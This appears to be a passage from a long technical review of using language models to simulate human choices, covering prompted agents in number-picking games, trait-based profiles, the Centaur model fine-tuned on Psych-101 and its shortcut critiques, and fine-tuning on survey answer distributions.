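| Uniform guessing | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.22 | 1.24 |

The prompted agents stay ahead in every column, but at the 20% setting they gave people's choices only 1.22 times the probability that uniform guessing did (last row). Their lead over each of the other three models was larger than that, so all three did worse than uniform guessing. The agents beat the established theories partly because those theories, in the form used here, predicted these games very badly.

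The ranking also changes with the measure. The equilibrium's most probable choice matched what people chose 30.4% of the time, compared with 28.5% for the cognitive hierarchy model, 24.3% for the prompted agents and 16.8% for unprompted GPT-4o. But before the adjustment, the equilibrium gives zero probability to more than half of people's choices, while the prompted agents give some probability to 94% of them. For simulating a population, a reasonable spread of probability across choices is usually more useful than a more accurate single guess.

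The cognitive hierarchy model could probably have done better. Manning and Horton set its average number of reasoning steps to 1.5, the value that Camerer and colleagues suggest for games without data. But Arad and Rubinstein had estimated 2.36 from the same students whose choices determined the prompt weights, so the agents had the benefit of data that the cognitive hierarchy model did not use. A version that allows mistakes at every level, like those that Zhu and colleagues fitted to two-action games, would also be a more demanding test.

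Both researchers declare a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose software ran the simulations, and Horton is an economic adviser to Anthropic. They registered the main analysis before collecting the human data, which made it harder to choose a favorable result afterward. The cognitive hierarchy comparison is an exception because they added it later in response to suggestions.

### What random sampling guarantees

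Because the researchers drew the games at random from a list fixed in advance, the results estimate an average for the whole list, including games that nobody played. For the comparison with unprompted GPT-4o, the 95% confidence interval is about 1.48 to 1.59. Three people per game are enough because errors in individual games tend to cancel out across the 1,490 games. The estimate holds for the list even if some of the games were in GPT-4o's training data.

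A mistake in removing duplicates made games under seven of the eleven bonus rules about twice as likely to be drawn as they should have been, so the average gives those games too much weight. Manning and Horton found similar results across the bonus rules, so the mistake probably made little difference.

A good average also does not guarantee a good prediction for any particular game. The prompted agents predicted better than the equilibrium in 62% of games and better than unprompted GPT-4o in 72%. Because so few people played each game, sampling noise moves these percentages toward 50%, so the true shares are probably higher.

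Random sampling provides no guarantee for games outside this family. The games vary, but all are one-shot games about picking a number, so most of the evidence belongs on the third rung of the out-of-sample ladder. Participants received no feedback and never played again, so the results cover first plays, not how people learn, retaliate or build trust. The results also apply only to GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Another model might respond differently to the same prompts, although researchers could check this against the existing human choices.

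The instructions also followed one template, so the test provides little evidence of how the agents would respond to a differently worded game. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to examine this. It changes the description of simple economic decisions while keeping the payoffs the same. It then fits a statistical model to a language model's choices under some descriptions and checks how well it predicts the language model's choices under another.

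### Profiles built from earlier players

A theory may suggest dozens of traits that a prompt could mention. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses human data to decide which to include. The researchers collected candidate traits from the literature for three kinds of game: public goods games, three-player bargaining over chips, and Manning and Horton's family of number-picking games. A language model then read the records of earlier players and rated each player from 0 to 10 on every trait for which it found direct evidence.

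A second language model, GPT-5 mini, then played using these profiles. The researchers began with the trait that most improved the match to human results and added others only if they improved it further. In each kind of game, the search stopped at two traits. The final tests used new participants and new rules, such as bargaining with four types of chip instead of two or three.

The researchers scored each simulation by its Wasserstein distance from the human data, on a scale where 0 is no better than a simple uninformed prediction and 100 is as close as a second sample of people would typically be.

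| | Public goods | Bargaining | Number-picking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | −1.0 | 40.5 | 12.2 |
| Best general-purpose personas | 18.6 | 50.8 | 37.1 |
| All traits | 62.5 | 53.1 | 70.8 |
| Best single trait | 65.5 | 77.5 | 73.5 |

The best trait in public goods games was how sharply a player cuts contributions after others behave badly. In bargaining, it was a tendency to propose large packages of chips, and in the number-picking games, it was sensitivity to payoffs. Longer descriptions gave no clear benefit, and in bargaining they made the match worse. Traits from the literature did not always help. In public goods games, 6 of the 19 traits tested singly made predictions for the new games worse, including a tendency to make promises about future contributions. A trait's usefulness in the earlier experiments was a good predictor of its usefulness in the new games, with rank correlations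 of 0.77 to 0.89.

The number-picking score needs a large qualification because it pools requests from many games that share a bonus rule. When Na and colleagues scored each game separately, the model did better without a profile. With profiles, the model apparently produced the right overall mix of high and low requests but made them in the wrong games. That would be a serious fault in a simulated opponent, which has to respond to the game it is playing. Manning and Horton scored their agents game by game, so their result does not have this problem.

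Na and colleagues also tried to improve the general-purpose personas by giving more weight to simulated results that were too rare in the earlier data. This reduced the error by 25% to 35% in the number-picking games and made no clear difference in the other two. The personas still matched people less well than the best single trait did. Reweighting cannot add behavior that none of the prompts produce, though it can correct how often each type of player appears.

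Profiles were much less reliable on the fourth rung of the ladder, where the researchers moved them to another kind of game. Profiles from public goods and bargaining games improved the simulation of number-picking games, but the payoff-sensitivity profile from the number-picking games lowered the public goods score from −1.0 to −68.0. A profile based on one number may contain too little information about how a person treats a group over many rounds. The best traits also changed when the researchers used other language models, so profiles may need to be selected again for each new model.

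## Fine-tuning language models on psychology experiments

Fine-tuning changes the language model itself, whereas selecting prompts can only bring out behavior that the model already produces. If the training data cover enough different experiments, the model might learn regularities in human behavior that carry over to tasks outside the data. Centaur is the best-known attempt to do this.

### Writing 160 experiments as text

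Binz, Akata and colleagues describe Centaur's training data, a collection called Psych-101, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, the version of the Centaur paper that *Nature* published in 2025. Psych-101 contains 10,681,650 choices that 60,092 people made in 160 experiments. The researchers looked for studies with public records of every choice and converted each study into text themselves.

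Each transcript in Psych-101 covers one person's whole session, as in its successor, Psych-201. In a typical example, which psychologists call a bandit task, the person chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, B and C. The text records each choice and its result, for example that the person pressed C and lost 8 points, then pressed B and got 0. Special marks surround each response. In other experiments, people recall digits, sort shapes into categories, choose between lotteries or pick the odd one out of three objects.

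Because the experiments share a format, one model can learn from all of them, but the format excludes experiments that cannot be expressed in words. Most participants come from rich Western countries, and the collection includes little information about individuals, such as age or personality.

The earlier preprint of the Centaur paper lists results for 40 kinds of task, and none is recognizably a game against another player. Judging by that list, the training data includes no strategic interaction. People in these experiments weigh risks and learn which actions are rewarded, both of which matter in games, but they don't have to predict what an opponent will do or decide whether to punish one. Binz and colleagues name economic games among the subjects they hope to add later, and Psych-201 does include a few.

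### Training a small addition to a large model

Centaur starts from Llama 3.1 70B, an open base model with 70 billion parameters. Adjusting all of them would take far more memory than a single processor has. Binz and colleagues instead left the original parameters unchanged, stored each one in only four bits, and trained small additions called low-rank adapters. Where a layer of the network multiplies its input X by a matrix of parameters W, the adapter adds a second term:

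Y = XW + α X L₁ L₂

If the layer has 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, W contains about 67 million numbers. In an adapter of rank 8, L₁ has 8,192 rows and 8 columns, and L₂ has 8 rows and 8,192 columns, for a total of only 131,072 numbers. Multiplying X by L₁ reduces the input to eight numbers, which L₂ turns into a correction to the layer's output. The constant α scales this correction. Centaur's adapters have rank 8, and together they have 0.15% as many parameters as Llama.

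Training minimizes the same cross-entropy loss as for the chess clones, but counts only the human responses and treats the rest of the transcript as input. The 10.7 million choices are scattered through 254 million tokens, so if every token counted, the model would mostly be trained to predict the experimenters' wording and the random payouts of slot machines.

Training took about five days on one processor. The researchers went through the data only once because more passes led to overfitting. To check whether any kind of further training would improve predictions, they also tested three versions of Llama fine-tuned for other purposes, such as following instructions or reasoning. These versions predicted people's choices no better than the base model.

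### Results by distance from the training data

Binz and colleagues tested next-choice prediction on new people and then on increasingly unfamiliar experiments. The table shows the average NLL:

| Test | Responses | Centaur | Llama 3.1 70B | Specialized cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New people, same experiments | 992,867 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 9,702 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
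| New structure (three slot machines) | 510,154 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| New domain (logical reasoning) | 99,204 | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

To test Centaur on new people, the researchers trained it on data from 90% of each experiment's participants and held out the other 10%. The 0.14 difference between Centaur and Llama means Centaur assigned about 15% more probability to people's actual choices, on a geometric average. Fine-tuning improved the predictions in every experiment. According to the paper, Centaur also beat the specialized models in all experiments but one, although the preprint's table shows two exceptions, a grammar test and a bandit task called the horizon task.

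The specialized models are formulas from the psychological literature, and the comparison puts them at some disadvantage. Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters for all participants, so a formula for choices between lotteries makes the same predictions for a cautious person and a reckless one. Centaur's input includes all of the person's earlier choices, so its predictions can reflect that person's caution.

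With the new cover story, people choose a magic carpet and then choose again where it lands. Guessing uniformly between two options gives an NLL of 0.69, so Llama and the cognitive model were only slightly better than guessing, while Centaur was clearly better.

The task with three slot machines is fairly similar to tasks in Psych-101, which include bandit tasks with two options and others with more than three. The cognitive model scored poorly, not far below the 1.10 of uniform guessing, partly because its parameters came from a two-option task.

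The logic questions, modeled on the American law school admission test, are the most distant from the training data, and their result is the hardest to interpret. Questions on the real test offer five answers, and guessing uniformly among five gives an NLL of 1.61. If every response were a choice among five answers, Centaur would be slightly worse than guessing. The sessions may also include responses that are harder to predict, such as people's estimates of their own scores, so the comparison is uncertain. But Centaur's lead over Llama is weak evidence that it predicts how people reason about logic.

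Six more experiments covered topics outside the training data, and Centaur predicted people's behavior significantly better than Llama in five of them. The most relevant to simulated opponents is a set of about 3,900 choices in repeated economic games, apparently the same prisoner's dilemmas and battles of the sexes that Shapira and colleagues used later. The reported test statistic implies a Cohen's d of about 0.26, slightly more than the 0.20 for new people in familiar experiments. So training on tasks without opponents can improve predictions of how people play against opponents.

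In their 2026 study of post-training, Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on the tasks that were new in Psych-201. Centaur again predicted people's behavior better than its base model did, by an average d of 0.28.

Centaur's lead over Llama therefore shows no sign of shrinking with distance, which is surprising if the lead comes from knowledge about particular tasks. One likely reason is that fine-tuning corrects overconfidence. Llama's NLL was 0.76 on described lotteries and 0.73 on choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Both are worse than uniform guessing, which can happen only if a model gives too little probability to choices people make. Learning to make less confident predictions and learning the transcript layout would help with any new experiment in the same format, and neither requires knowing much about how people decide.

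### How large the model has to be

In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) fine-tuned fourteen base models with 135 million to 14 billion parameters on Psych-101, using nearly the same method for each. Most of their comparisons use five Qwen and three Llama models. The other six belong to families in which the larger models are also newer and accept longer transcripts, so the effect of size is hard to isolate.

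Model size hardly affected performance on new people in familiar experiments. The eight models had average NLLs between 0.509 and 0.537, and Centaur scored 0.524 when Oh and Gobet ran it on the same software. The smallest Qwen model scored 0.528 with 0.6 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of Centaur's size. Increasing adapter rank improved scores more than increasing model size. At rank 64, the smallest Qwen model scored 0.513, while the 14-billion-parameter one scored 0.516 at rank 4.

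More participants would not help much either. Oh and Gobet repeatedly doubled the training data for the largest Qwen model, and its NLL fell by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and then 0.008. Every training subset included all 160 experiments, so the result doesn't show how much adding new kinds of experiment would help.

On 18 experiments from Psych-201 that were not in the training data, the same eight models had NLLs from 0.788 to 1.033, a spread almost nine times as wide. Only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models, the Qwen models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, beat the best model without this fine-tuning, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model, which had an NLL of 0.869.

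### Why this agrees with the gain on Psych-201

It may seem odd that Centaur gained on Psych-201 while most of Oh and Gobet's models lost to an untrained one. The explanation is mainly that the comparisons differ. Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with its own base model, whereas the count of three comes from comparing every model with the best base model in the study, which is larger than nearly all of them. When each model is set against its own base, the results agree:

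| Base model | Familiar experiments, before → after fine-tuning | New experiments, before → after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.73 → 0.53 | 1.03 → 0.92 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 0.65 → 0.51 | 0.87 → 0.79 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 0.83 → 0.54 | 1.15 → 1.03 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.67 → 0.51 | 0.97 → 0.88 |

Fine-tuning lowered NLL on the new experiments for all eight Qwen and Llama models, by 0.08 to 0.12. For the smallest Qwen model, fine-tuning lowered it by 0.11, while switching to the 14-billion-parameter base model lowered it by 0.16. On familiar experiments, fine-tuning helped more than size, with a reduction of 0.20 compared with 0.08. Centaur is both large and fine-tuned, and its NLL of 0.82 on the new experiments is also lower than that of the Qwen model without fine-tuning. Binz and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in Minitaur, an 8-billion-parameter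 version of Centaur that did well near its training data but was less reliable elsewhere.

The number three also depends on how the scores are averaged. In three of the 18 experiments, people answer on open-ended scales or mix such answers with choices. NLLs in these experiments are as high as 4, so they strongly influence the average. For the other 15, Oh and Gobet calculated how much each model improved on uniform guessing, as a share of the greatest possible improvement. The untrained Qwen model scored 0.37. Five of the fourteen fine-tuned models scored higher, and Centaur scored highest, at 0.46.

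Some failures don't show up in the averages. Fine-tuning raised the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model's NLL from 0.28 to 0.63 on the Stroop task, a new experiment in which people have to ignore the name of a color printed in ink of another color. It also made six of the eight models significantly worse at school mathematics problems, by 5 to 25 percentage points, although Binz and colleagues found no significant loss in Centaur. A simulated opponent that is worse at mathematics might misjudge the value of its moves.

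Ten of the 18 experiments are also less new, since they use bandit tasks, two-step tasks and other kinds of decisions that Psych-101 covers. None is an economic game. The results suggest that someone building a simulated opponent for an unfamiliar game should start from a large base model, but the experiments do not test this directly.

### The case that Centaur relies on shortcuts

A model may predict people's choices accurately from a pattern that has little to do with how they decide, such as, in an extreme case, a rule that repeats the last choice. Oh and Gobet trace this general concern partly to a 2025 critique of Centaur by Bowers and colleagues. Overall accuracy cannot show whether a model uses the information that participants used or just the most predictive pattern in the transcript.

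Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu tested this in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut That Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025). They removed crucial information from the prompts in four experiments. In one condition, the prompts contained little more than the person's earlier choices. Centaur still predicted people much better than the cognitive models did.

The remaining text might have let Centaur work out what the task was. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, therefore went further, using three kinds of altered transcript:

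- One had no instructions but kept the description of each trial.
- Another replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time, whatever else the text contained.
- The last kept nothing except the sequence of responses.

Centaur beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two when it was given only the responses. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. But they found that it predicted people's behavior significantly better with the original transcripts than with any of the altered ones, so it must make some use of what they removed.

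Testing Centaur without instructions can show that it doesn't need them, but not that it ignores them when they are present. For example, in one task, people decide which trees to plant in two gardens, and after each decision the transcript gives the points they won or would have won. A reader could infer the rules from a few such lines.

The order to answer J is a poor test of understanding. Liu and Ding expected a model that follows instructions to choose J throughout. But Centaur is meant to predict a person's choices, and the rest of the transcript showed that this person was plainly not obeying the order, so a good predictor should disregard it. In another of the tasks, J was not a possible answer, because the responses were phrases such as "somewhat low".

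Transcripts with only the responses provide the strongest evidence for shortcuts, because they give Centaur nothing else to use. The benchmark is weak, though. Liu and Ding chose the four tasks on which Centaur had its largest lead over the cognitive models, and those models tend to do badly on such tasks. In the gardening task, the cognitive model's NLL is 0.91, which is worse than the 0.69 that uniform guessing would score, so beating that model takes little information.

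Binz and colleagues estimated a noise ceiling for two experiments, one on lotteries and one on choosing between sooner and later rewards, and Centaur exceeded it in both. This is possible because the standard estimate ignores the information in a person's earlier choices. When the researchers presented each choice on its own, Centaur only matched the cognitive models and reached about half of the estimated ceiling. Its lead over those models in these two experiments therefore came from people's earlier choices.

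A person's history can help a model predict their next choice. Someone who has turned down five risky lotteries is probably cautious, and a player whose partner has just defected has a reason to retaliate. Using the history becomes a problem when the model relies on it instead of the situation the person is facing.

### What happens when the stimuli are masked

Oh and Gobet tried to find out which parts of a transcript their models use. They divide it into the instructions, the stimuli (what the person saw), the feedback and the person's earlier choices. They then removed these step by step in 27 experiments and measured how much of the models' advantage over guessing remained:

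R = (ln k − NLL with parts removed) / (ln k − NLL with the full transcript)

Here k is the number of possible responses, and ln k is the NLL of uniform guessing. R is 1 if the model loses nothing and 0 if it does no better than guessing. The important step, masking, keeps the layout of each trial but replaces its content with vague phrases, such as "some points" for the number of points and "a shape" for a big black square.

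| What the model receives | R | Share of the total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1.00 | |
| Transcript without instructions | 0.84 | 12.5% |
| Masked stimuli and feedback | −0.12 | 75.7% |
| Earlier choices only | −0.26 | 11.7% |

In the last two rows, the models also received a minimal statement of the available responses. Masking accounts for 75.7% of the total fall in R from 1.00 to −0.26, which the paper's abstract describes as destroying 75.7% of the learned information. Masking alone lowered R from 0.84 to below zero, so the models no longer did better than guessing.

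This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that such models need only the history of choices, or only the layout of the trials. It agrees with Liu and Ding on one point, since removing the instructions reduced accuracy only slightly. Xie and Zhu's finding still holds, but more narrowly. In Oh and Gobet's data, much of the accuracy depended on earlier choices in two of the sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu examined, but not on average across the 27 experiments.

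But the masking test probably exaggerates how much the models depend on content. A model that lacked information could guess uniformly and score 0. A negative score means the model made confident mistakes, perhaps because a transcript full of phrases like "some points" is unlike anything in its training data. Some of the drop in score may therefore come from the strange input. The test also used Oh and Gobet's eight smaller models, not Centaur, though the training method was almost the same.

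Even a large loss would show only that the models use the content, not that they use it as people do. If a transcript omits a lottery's prizes, no model can predict the choice well, whether or not it responds to them as people do.

In their other test, Oh and Gobet shuffled the order of a person's earlier trials. This hardly changed the fine-tuned models' predictions in the odd-one-out task, where order should not matter because each set of three objects is independent of the others. Shuffling did change the predictions in the experiment on sooner or later rewards, where each offer depends on the person's previous answer. Oh and Gobet take this as a sign that the models adapt to the structure of each task.

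That conclusion is tentative because it rests on only two experiments, and the second result has another possible explanation. The experimenter's procedure keeps adjusting the offers until the person is undecided. A model that has learned how the procedure works can predict many answers from the pattern of offers, without a good account of how people value money over time. A game against an AI agent has no such procedure to exploit.

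### An opponent that misses a change in payoffs

Suppose pairs of people play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, and players repeat their last choice 90% of the time. A model that uses only this rule has a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 0.33 per round, much better than the 0.69 from random guessing. Before round six, the experimenter announces that defecting against a cooperator now earns 50 points instead of 5, and 80% of the players switch from cooperating to defecting.

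The model still gives each switch a probability of only 10%, so its NLL for that round is 1.86. In round seven, its input includes the players' new choices, and its predictions are good again. Its average NLL over the nine rounds after the first is 0.50, still well below 0.69, so a table of average scores would barely show that the model failed to predict the most important event in the game.

The same model would do much worse as a simulated opponent, because it would have no human choices to correct it after round six. Only 10% of its simulated cooperators would defect in that round, and the rest would keep cooperating almost as before. An AI agent tested against them would seem able to keep an opponent's trust at any stakes.

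Centaur's input is much richer than this, and nobody has shown that it would make the same mistake, but its training does little to prevent it. Where the rules stay the same for a whole session, the person's earlier choices already reflect the payoffs, so a model that only extends the pattern of choices can reach as low a loss as one that understands the payoffs. Psych-101 also includes a bandit task in which the value of four options drifts over time, and Centaur's NLL there is 0.70, compared with 1.39 for guessing. Even this score does not show that Centaur understands the payoffs, because the input also contains the person's own reactions to the drift, and Centaur may be extending those.

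The existing tests do not address this problem directly, because they delete or blur information instead of changing it. A better test would change the payoffs partway through a game, have people play the altered game, and compare the model's predictions with people's choices in the first round after the change, before the history includes their reactions to it.

### A model without a theory

Another objection is that Centaur does not explain human behavior, however accurately it predicts it. Oh and Gobet contrast models like it with traditional cognitive architectures, programs that specify how memory, attention and decisions work together. A model fine-tuned on Psych-101 does not specify any such mechanism. Oh and Gobet suggest using it instead to estimate how much of people's behavior is predictable, so that psychologists can see where their theories fall short.

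Binz and colleagues give an example from an experiment in which people choose between two products using ratings from four experts of differing reliability. They gave the transcripts to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which generated the hypothesis that people choose the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Written as a formula, this rule fitted the data better than the three theories from the original study, but much worse than Centaur. The researchers then examined the choices that Centaur predicted well but the rule did not, and found that people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A revised formula that combines the number of positive ratings with the experts' reliability fitted the data as well as Centaur.

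A trained model's accuracy gives only a lower bound on how predictable behavior is, because a better model might predict more. Oh and Gobet's models score similarly on familiar experiments, which suggests a noise ceiling, but they all learned from the same data by the same method and could be missing the same patterns. Oh and Gobet consider the estimates trustworthy only for the kinds of experiment in Psych-101.

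A theory mainly helps someone building a simulated opponent judge where it is likely to stop matching human behavior. If the opponent follows a fitted formula, the builder can see which payoffs enter the calculation and work out what the opponent will do if one of them doubles. To find this out for Centaur, the builder has to run it and compare the result with what people do.

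## Fine-tuning on the spread of answers in a population

Centaur learned from one person's choices at a time. Someone who wants a group of simulated players with a realistic spread of answers could instead train a model on the share of people who gave each answer. Most of the evidence on this approach comes from surveys, where many people answer the same question.

### Two loss functions with the same optimum

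Training on individual responses minimizes the familiar cross-entropy loss,

L_individual = −(1/n) Σ ln q(xᵢ | sᵢ)

where xᵢ is person i's response and sᵢ is the prompt, which contains the question and a description of the person. Training on distributions first groups the people who share a prompt. If p(a | s) is the share of them who gave answer a, and there are m different prompts, the loss is

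L_distribution = (1/m) Σₛ Σₐ p(a | s) ln [p(a | s) / q(a | s)]

which is the average KL divergence from people to the model.

Suppose ten people receive the same prompt, and seven answer yes. The individual loss is −0.7 ln q(yes) − 0.3 ln q(no). The distribution loss is the same expression minus 0.611, which does not depend on the model. Both are lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. As with the chess clones, training on individual answers therefore doesn't push a model toward the majority answer.

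Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, compared several versions of the training data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on the answers of 22 American groups to 3,229 survey questions, then tested it on about 500 others:

| Training data | Wasserstein distance from people |
|---|---|
| None | 0.173 |
| Only each group's most common answer | 0.163 |
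| 50 copies of each question, with answers in human proportions | 0.110 |
| 100 copies | 0.107 |
| The exact shares | 0.106 |

Suh and colleagues argue that rounding alone doesn't explain why the exact shares do better. But the differences in the last three rows are smaller than the rounding errors they give (0.01 and 0.005), so the results are consistent with a shared optimum. The practical advantage of using shares is speed, since one example replaces 100.

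All of these distances are far above 0.031, the distance between the respondents and a resample of them. Fine-tuning on the shares closed 47% of the gap between the untrained model and this benchmark. It closed 43% for groups absent from the training data, such as people over 65, so the model had learned something about how a group's description relates to its answers.

### Where limited data pull the losses apart

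The individual loss gives every person equal weight, while the distribution loss gives every group equal weight. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in group A say yes, and 8 of 10 in group B. A model that can fit each group separately will predict 50% and 80% under either loss. A model that cannot tell the groups apart will predict one number for both, which is 50.3% under the individual loss and 65% under the distribution loss. If the groups are really alike, ten people's answers distort the prediction for everyone under the distribution loss. If the groups differ, group B's answers barely affect the prediction under the individual loss.

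Fitting each group separately doesn't solve the problem, because a share based on ten people is typically off by about 16 percentage points. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, therefore compared fine-tuned models with the obvious alternative of using the small sample's own shares as the prediction. Their samples had 1,000 to 4,000 people, divided into many subgroups. Distribution training came closer than the sample's shares to the full survey in only 48% to 63% of subgroups, depending on the survey.

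Their remedy is a second stage of training on how answers shift when one background detail changes, for example from rural to urban. The method estimates each shift from many pairs of groups and uses it to correct the predictions for small groups. Its predictions were more accurate than the sample's own answer shares in 94% to 99% of subgroups, and matched the accuracy of samples more than twice as large. The method should work best when a detail has a similar effect in every group. Huang and colleagues tested it only on survey questions with fixed answer choices.

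### Too little variety, or too much

Small samples also affect how varied a model's answers are. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure variety by the chance C that two answers to the same prompt match. This is 0.50 for an even split between two answers and 0.58 for a 70–30 split. Dividing the model's chance by people's gives a ratio R, which is above 1 if the model varies too little. Averaged over repeated training on new samples,

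E[R] = 1 + [variance + squared bias + 2 Σ p(a) b(a)] / C

where b(a) is the model's average error in the probability of answer a, and C is the human value. The variance and squared bias can only reduce variety. If people split evenly and a model exactly reproduces a sample of ten, its probabilities are right on average, but lopsided samples raise the average chance of a match from 0.50 to 0.55. The last term can be positive or negative. It is negative for a model that starts out spreading probability too evenly and has not yet learned which answers people prefer.

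Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on individual answers to three large surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models gave answers with too little variety, and their median ratios were between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth model's ratio started near 1, rose as high as 2.2 with small training sets, and returned to near 1 with larger ones. With more than about 3,000 training answers, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey.

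A model that predicts 30–70 where people split 70–30 still has a ratio of 1, so a ratio of 1 does not show that the answers are right. However, a model whose predictions are close enough to people's answers must have about the right variety, because Skobelev and colleagues prove that the two chances of a match can differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence.

### Better distributions without better individual predictions

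Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a much broader dataset, SocSci210, for *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*. The dataset has 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 experiments, mostly on nationally representative American samples. An AI agent wrote the code that converted the original files. The agent counted a conversion as successful if the code ran and produced output, so some errors may remain.

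The researchers fine-tuned models on individual responses from 170 of the studies and tested them on the other 40. Each prompt describes a participant's demographics, the experimental condition and the question. Accuracy is again 1 minus the average error as a share of the answer scale, and distance is the Wasserstein distance from people's answers in each condition:

| Model | Accuracy | Distance |
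|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 61.2% | 0.203 |
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 0.174 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 72.9% | 0.205 |
| The same, prompted to reason first | 72.7% | 0.166 |
| The same, fine-tuned on responses | 69.5% | 0.151 |
| The same, fine-tuned on pairs of responses | 74.0% | 0.181 |
| Estimated bound | | 0.125 |

Fine-tuning on responses brought the model's distribution of answers closest to the human one, but it lowered accuracy by more than three points. Asking the model to reason first achieved most of the improvement in distribution without any training. Training on pairs, which teaches the model to prefer a participant's actual response to that of someone with different demographics, produced the best accuracy but reduced the distance between the distributions much less than fine-tuning on responses did.

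The two measures diverge because typical answers score well on accuracy, as they did in Peng and colleagues' tests of personas. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of ten 42-year-old men who see the same material. Five answer 0, two answer 1 and three answer 2. A model that always predicts 1 has an accuracy of 60%, though its answers have no spread. A model that draws its answers from the men's true distribution has an accuracy of 54%, because its random draws often differ from the answer of the particular man it is compared with. The real models show the same pattern. GPT-4o's answers had a standard deviation of 0.154 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.192 for people and 0.195 for a fine-tuned Llama model.

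The lower accuracy is therefore not good evidence that fine-tuning made the model worse at telling people apart. NLL would be a fairer test because it is lowest for the true distribution. The sampling settings may also have made the distributions worse. The training loss fits the model's probabilities at a temperature of 1, but the researchers sampled at 0.6, which would turn probabilities of 50%, 20% and 30% into about 61%, 13% and 26%.

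The bound of 0.125, which is the average distance between people's responses and random resamples of them, also looks too high. SocSci210 has about 480 responses per combination of condition and question, and resampling that many should give a distance below 0.02. A distance of 0.125 would be normal for ten responses or fewer. Perhaps many of the test combinations had very few responses. If not, the model is much further from the best possible result than comparing its distance of 0.151 with 0.125 suggests.

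The benefit of fine-tuning shrank with distance from the training data. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on responses, the results were:

| Test | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|
| New conditions in familiar studies | 0.219 | 0.077 |
| New questions in familiar studies | 0.224 | 0.125 |
| New studies | 0.219 | 0.153 |

On new conditions, the model beat the estimated bound of 0.090 for that test. The gains leveled off once the training data included about 10% of each study's participants.

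### Strategy or lower confidence in matrix games

None of these datasets tests whether a model understands a game. *Training Large Language Models on Human Strategic Behavior* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, comes closer by testing how well twelve language models predict the distribution of people's choices in more than 2,400 two-player games, apparently the ones Zhu and colleagues collected. Larger language models generally did better, but none did as well as a level-k model with quantal response.

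The thesis then fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on the human distributions, which improved their predictions. The models also came closer to both human play and the Nash equilibrium when asked to play the games themselves, which they had not been trained to do. But their confidence in their own choices fell by about the same amount in every game, whatever the payoffs. The thesis concludes that a model can match behavior better without understanding the situation better.

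Lowering a model's confidence uniformly can greatly improve its score. Suppose 90% of people choose A in one game and 60% in another, and a model predicts 99% in both. Its average cross-entropy loss is 1.16, and the lowest possible is 0.50. If training lowers the prediction to 75% in both games, the loss falls to 0.56. That is 90% of the possible improvement, but the model still makes the same prediction for both games. As an opponent, it would make as many mistakes in an easy game as in a hard one.

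One way to detect this is to compare fine-tuning with a single change of temperature. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) did so for opinion questions with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Using the best single temperature for all questions reduced the average distance from people's answers from 0.22 to 0.17, while fine-tuning on answer distributions reduced it to 0.13 on new questions. A uniform change could account for a little over half of the gain from fine-tuning, and the rest required adapting to the question. The matrix-game models need the same comparison.

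### Transfer between topics and damage elsewhere

Jo also trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on others. Almost every combination of topics showed some improvement, which suggests that part of the gain is a general correction such as lower confidence. The gains were largest when the topics were related. For example, training on questions about politics or COVID-19 helped most with questions about trust in institutions.

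Open-ended answers were harder to match. Jo used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, in which 100 people answer prompts such as one to name something people read besides books. On new questions, the total variation distance between the model's answers and people's fell only from 0.74 to 0.67, though Jo trained on a tenth of the data.

Both kinds of training had side effects. After training on opinions, the model did worse on nearly all of the 15 subjects shown from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It may have learned to spread its probability over the answer letters even when only one answer is correct. Training on *Family Feud* improved the model's MMLU results but made its writing worse. The model left about one in three short stories unfinished and usually ended its jokes before the punchline.

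This was a very small model, and Binz and colleagues found no significant loss of mathematical ability in the much larger Centaur. Still, training a simulated negotiator on accept-or-reject decisions could improve its choices while harming its messages, so both need testing.

### Fine-tuning on a pilot sample

Few researchers have thousands of records of the game they want to simulate. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a pilot study could help, using a security game with 929 American participants. Each participant plays a robber who can attack one of two beaches or neither. A queen announces where she has placed new security, but her announcement may be false. The player estimates the chances that the security is at the first beach only, the second only, or both before choosing. The experiment had eight versions,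 and its data had not been public, so the model could not have learned them during its original training.

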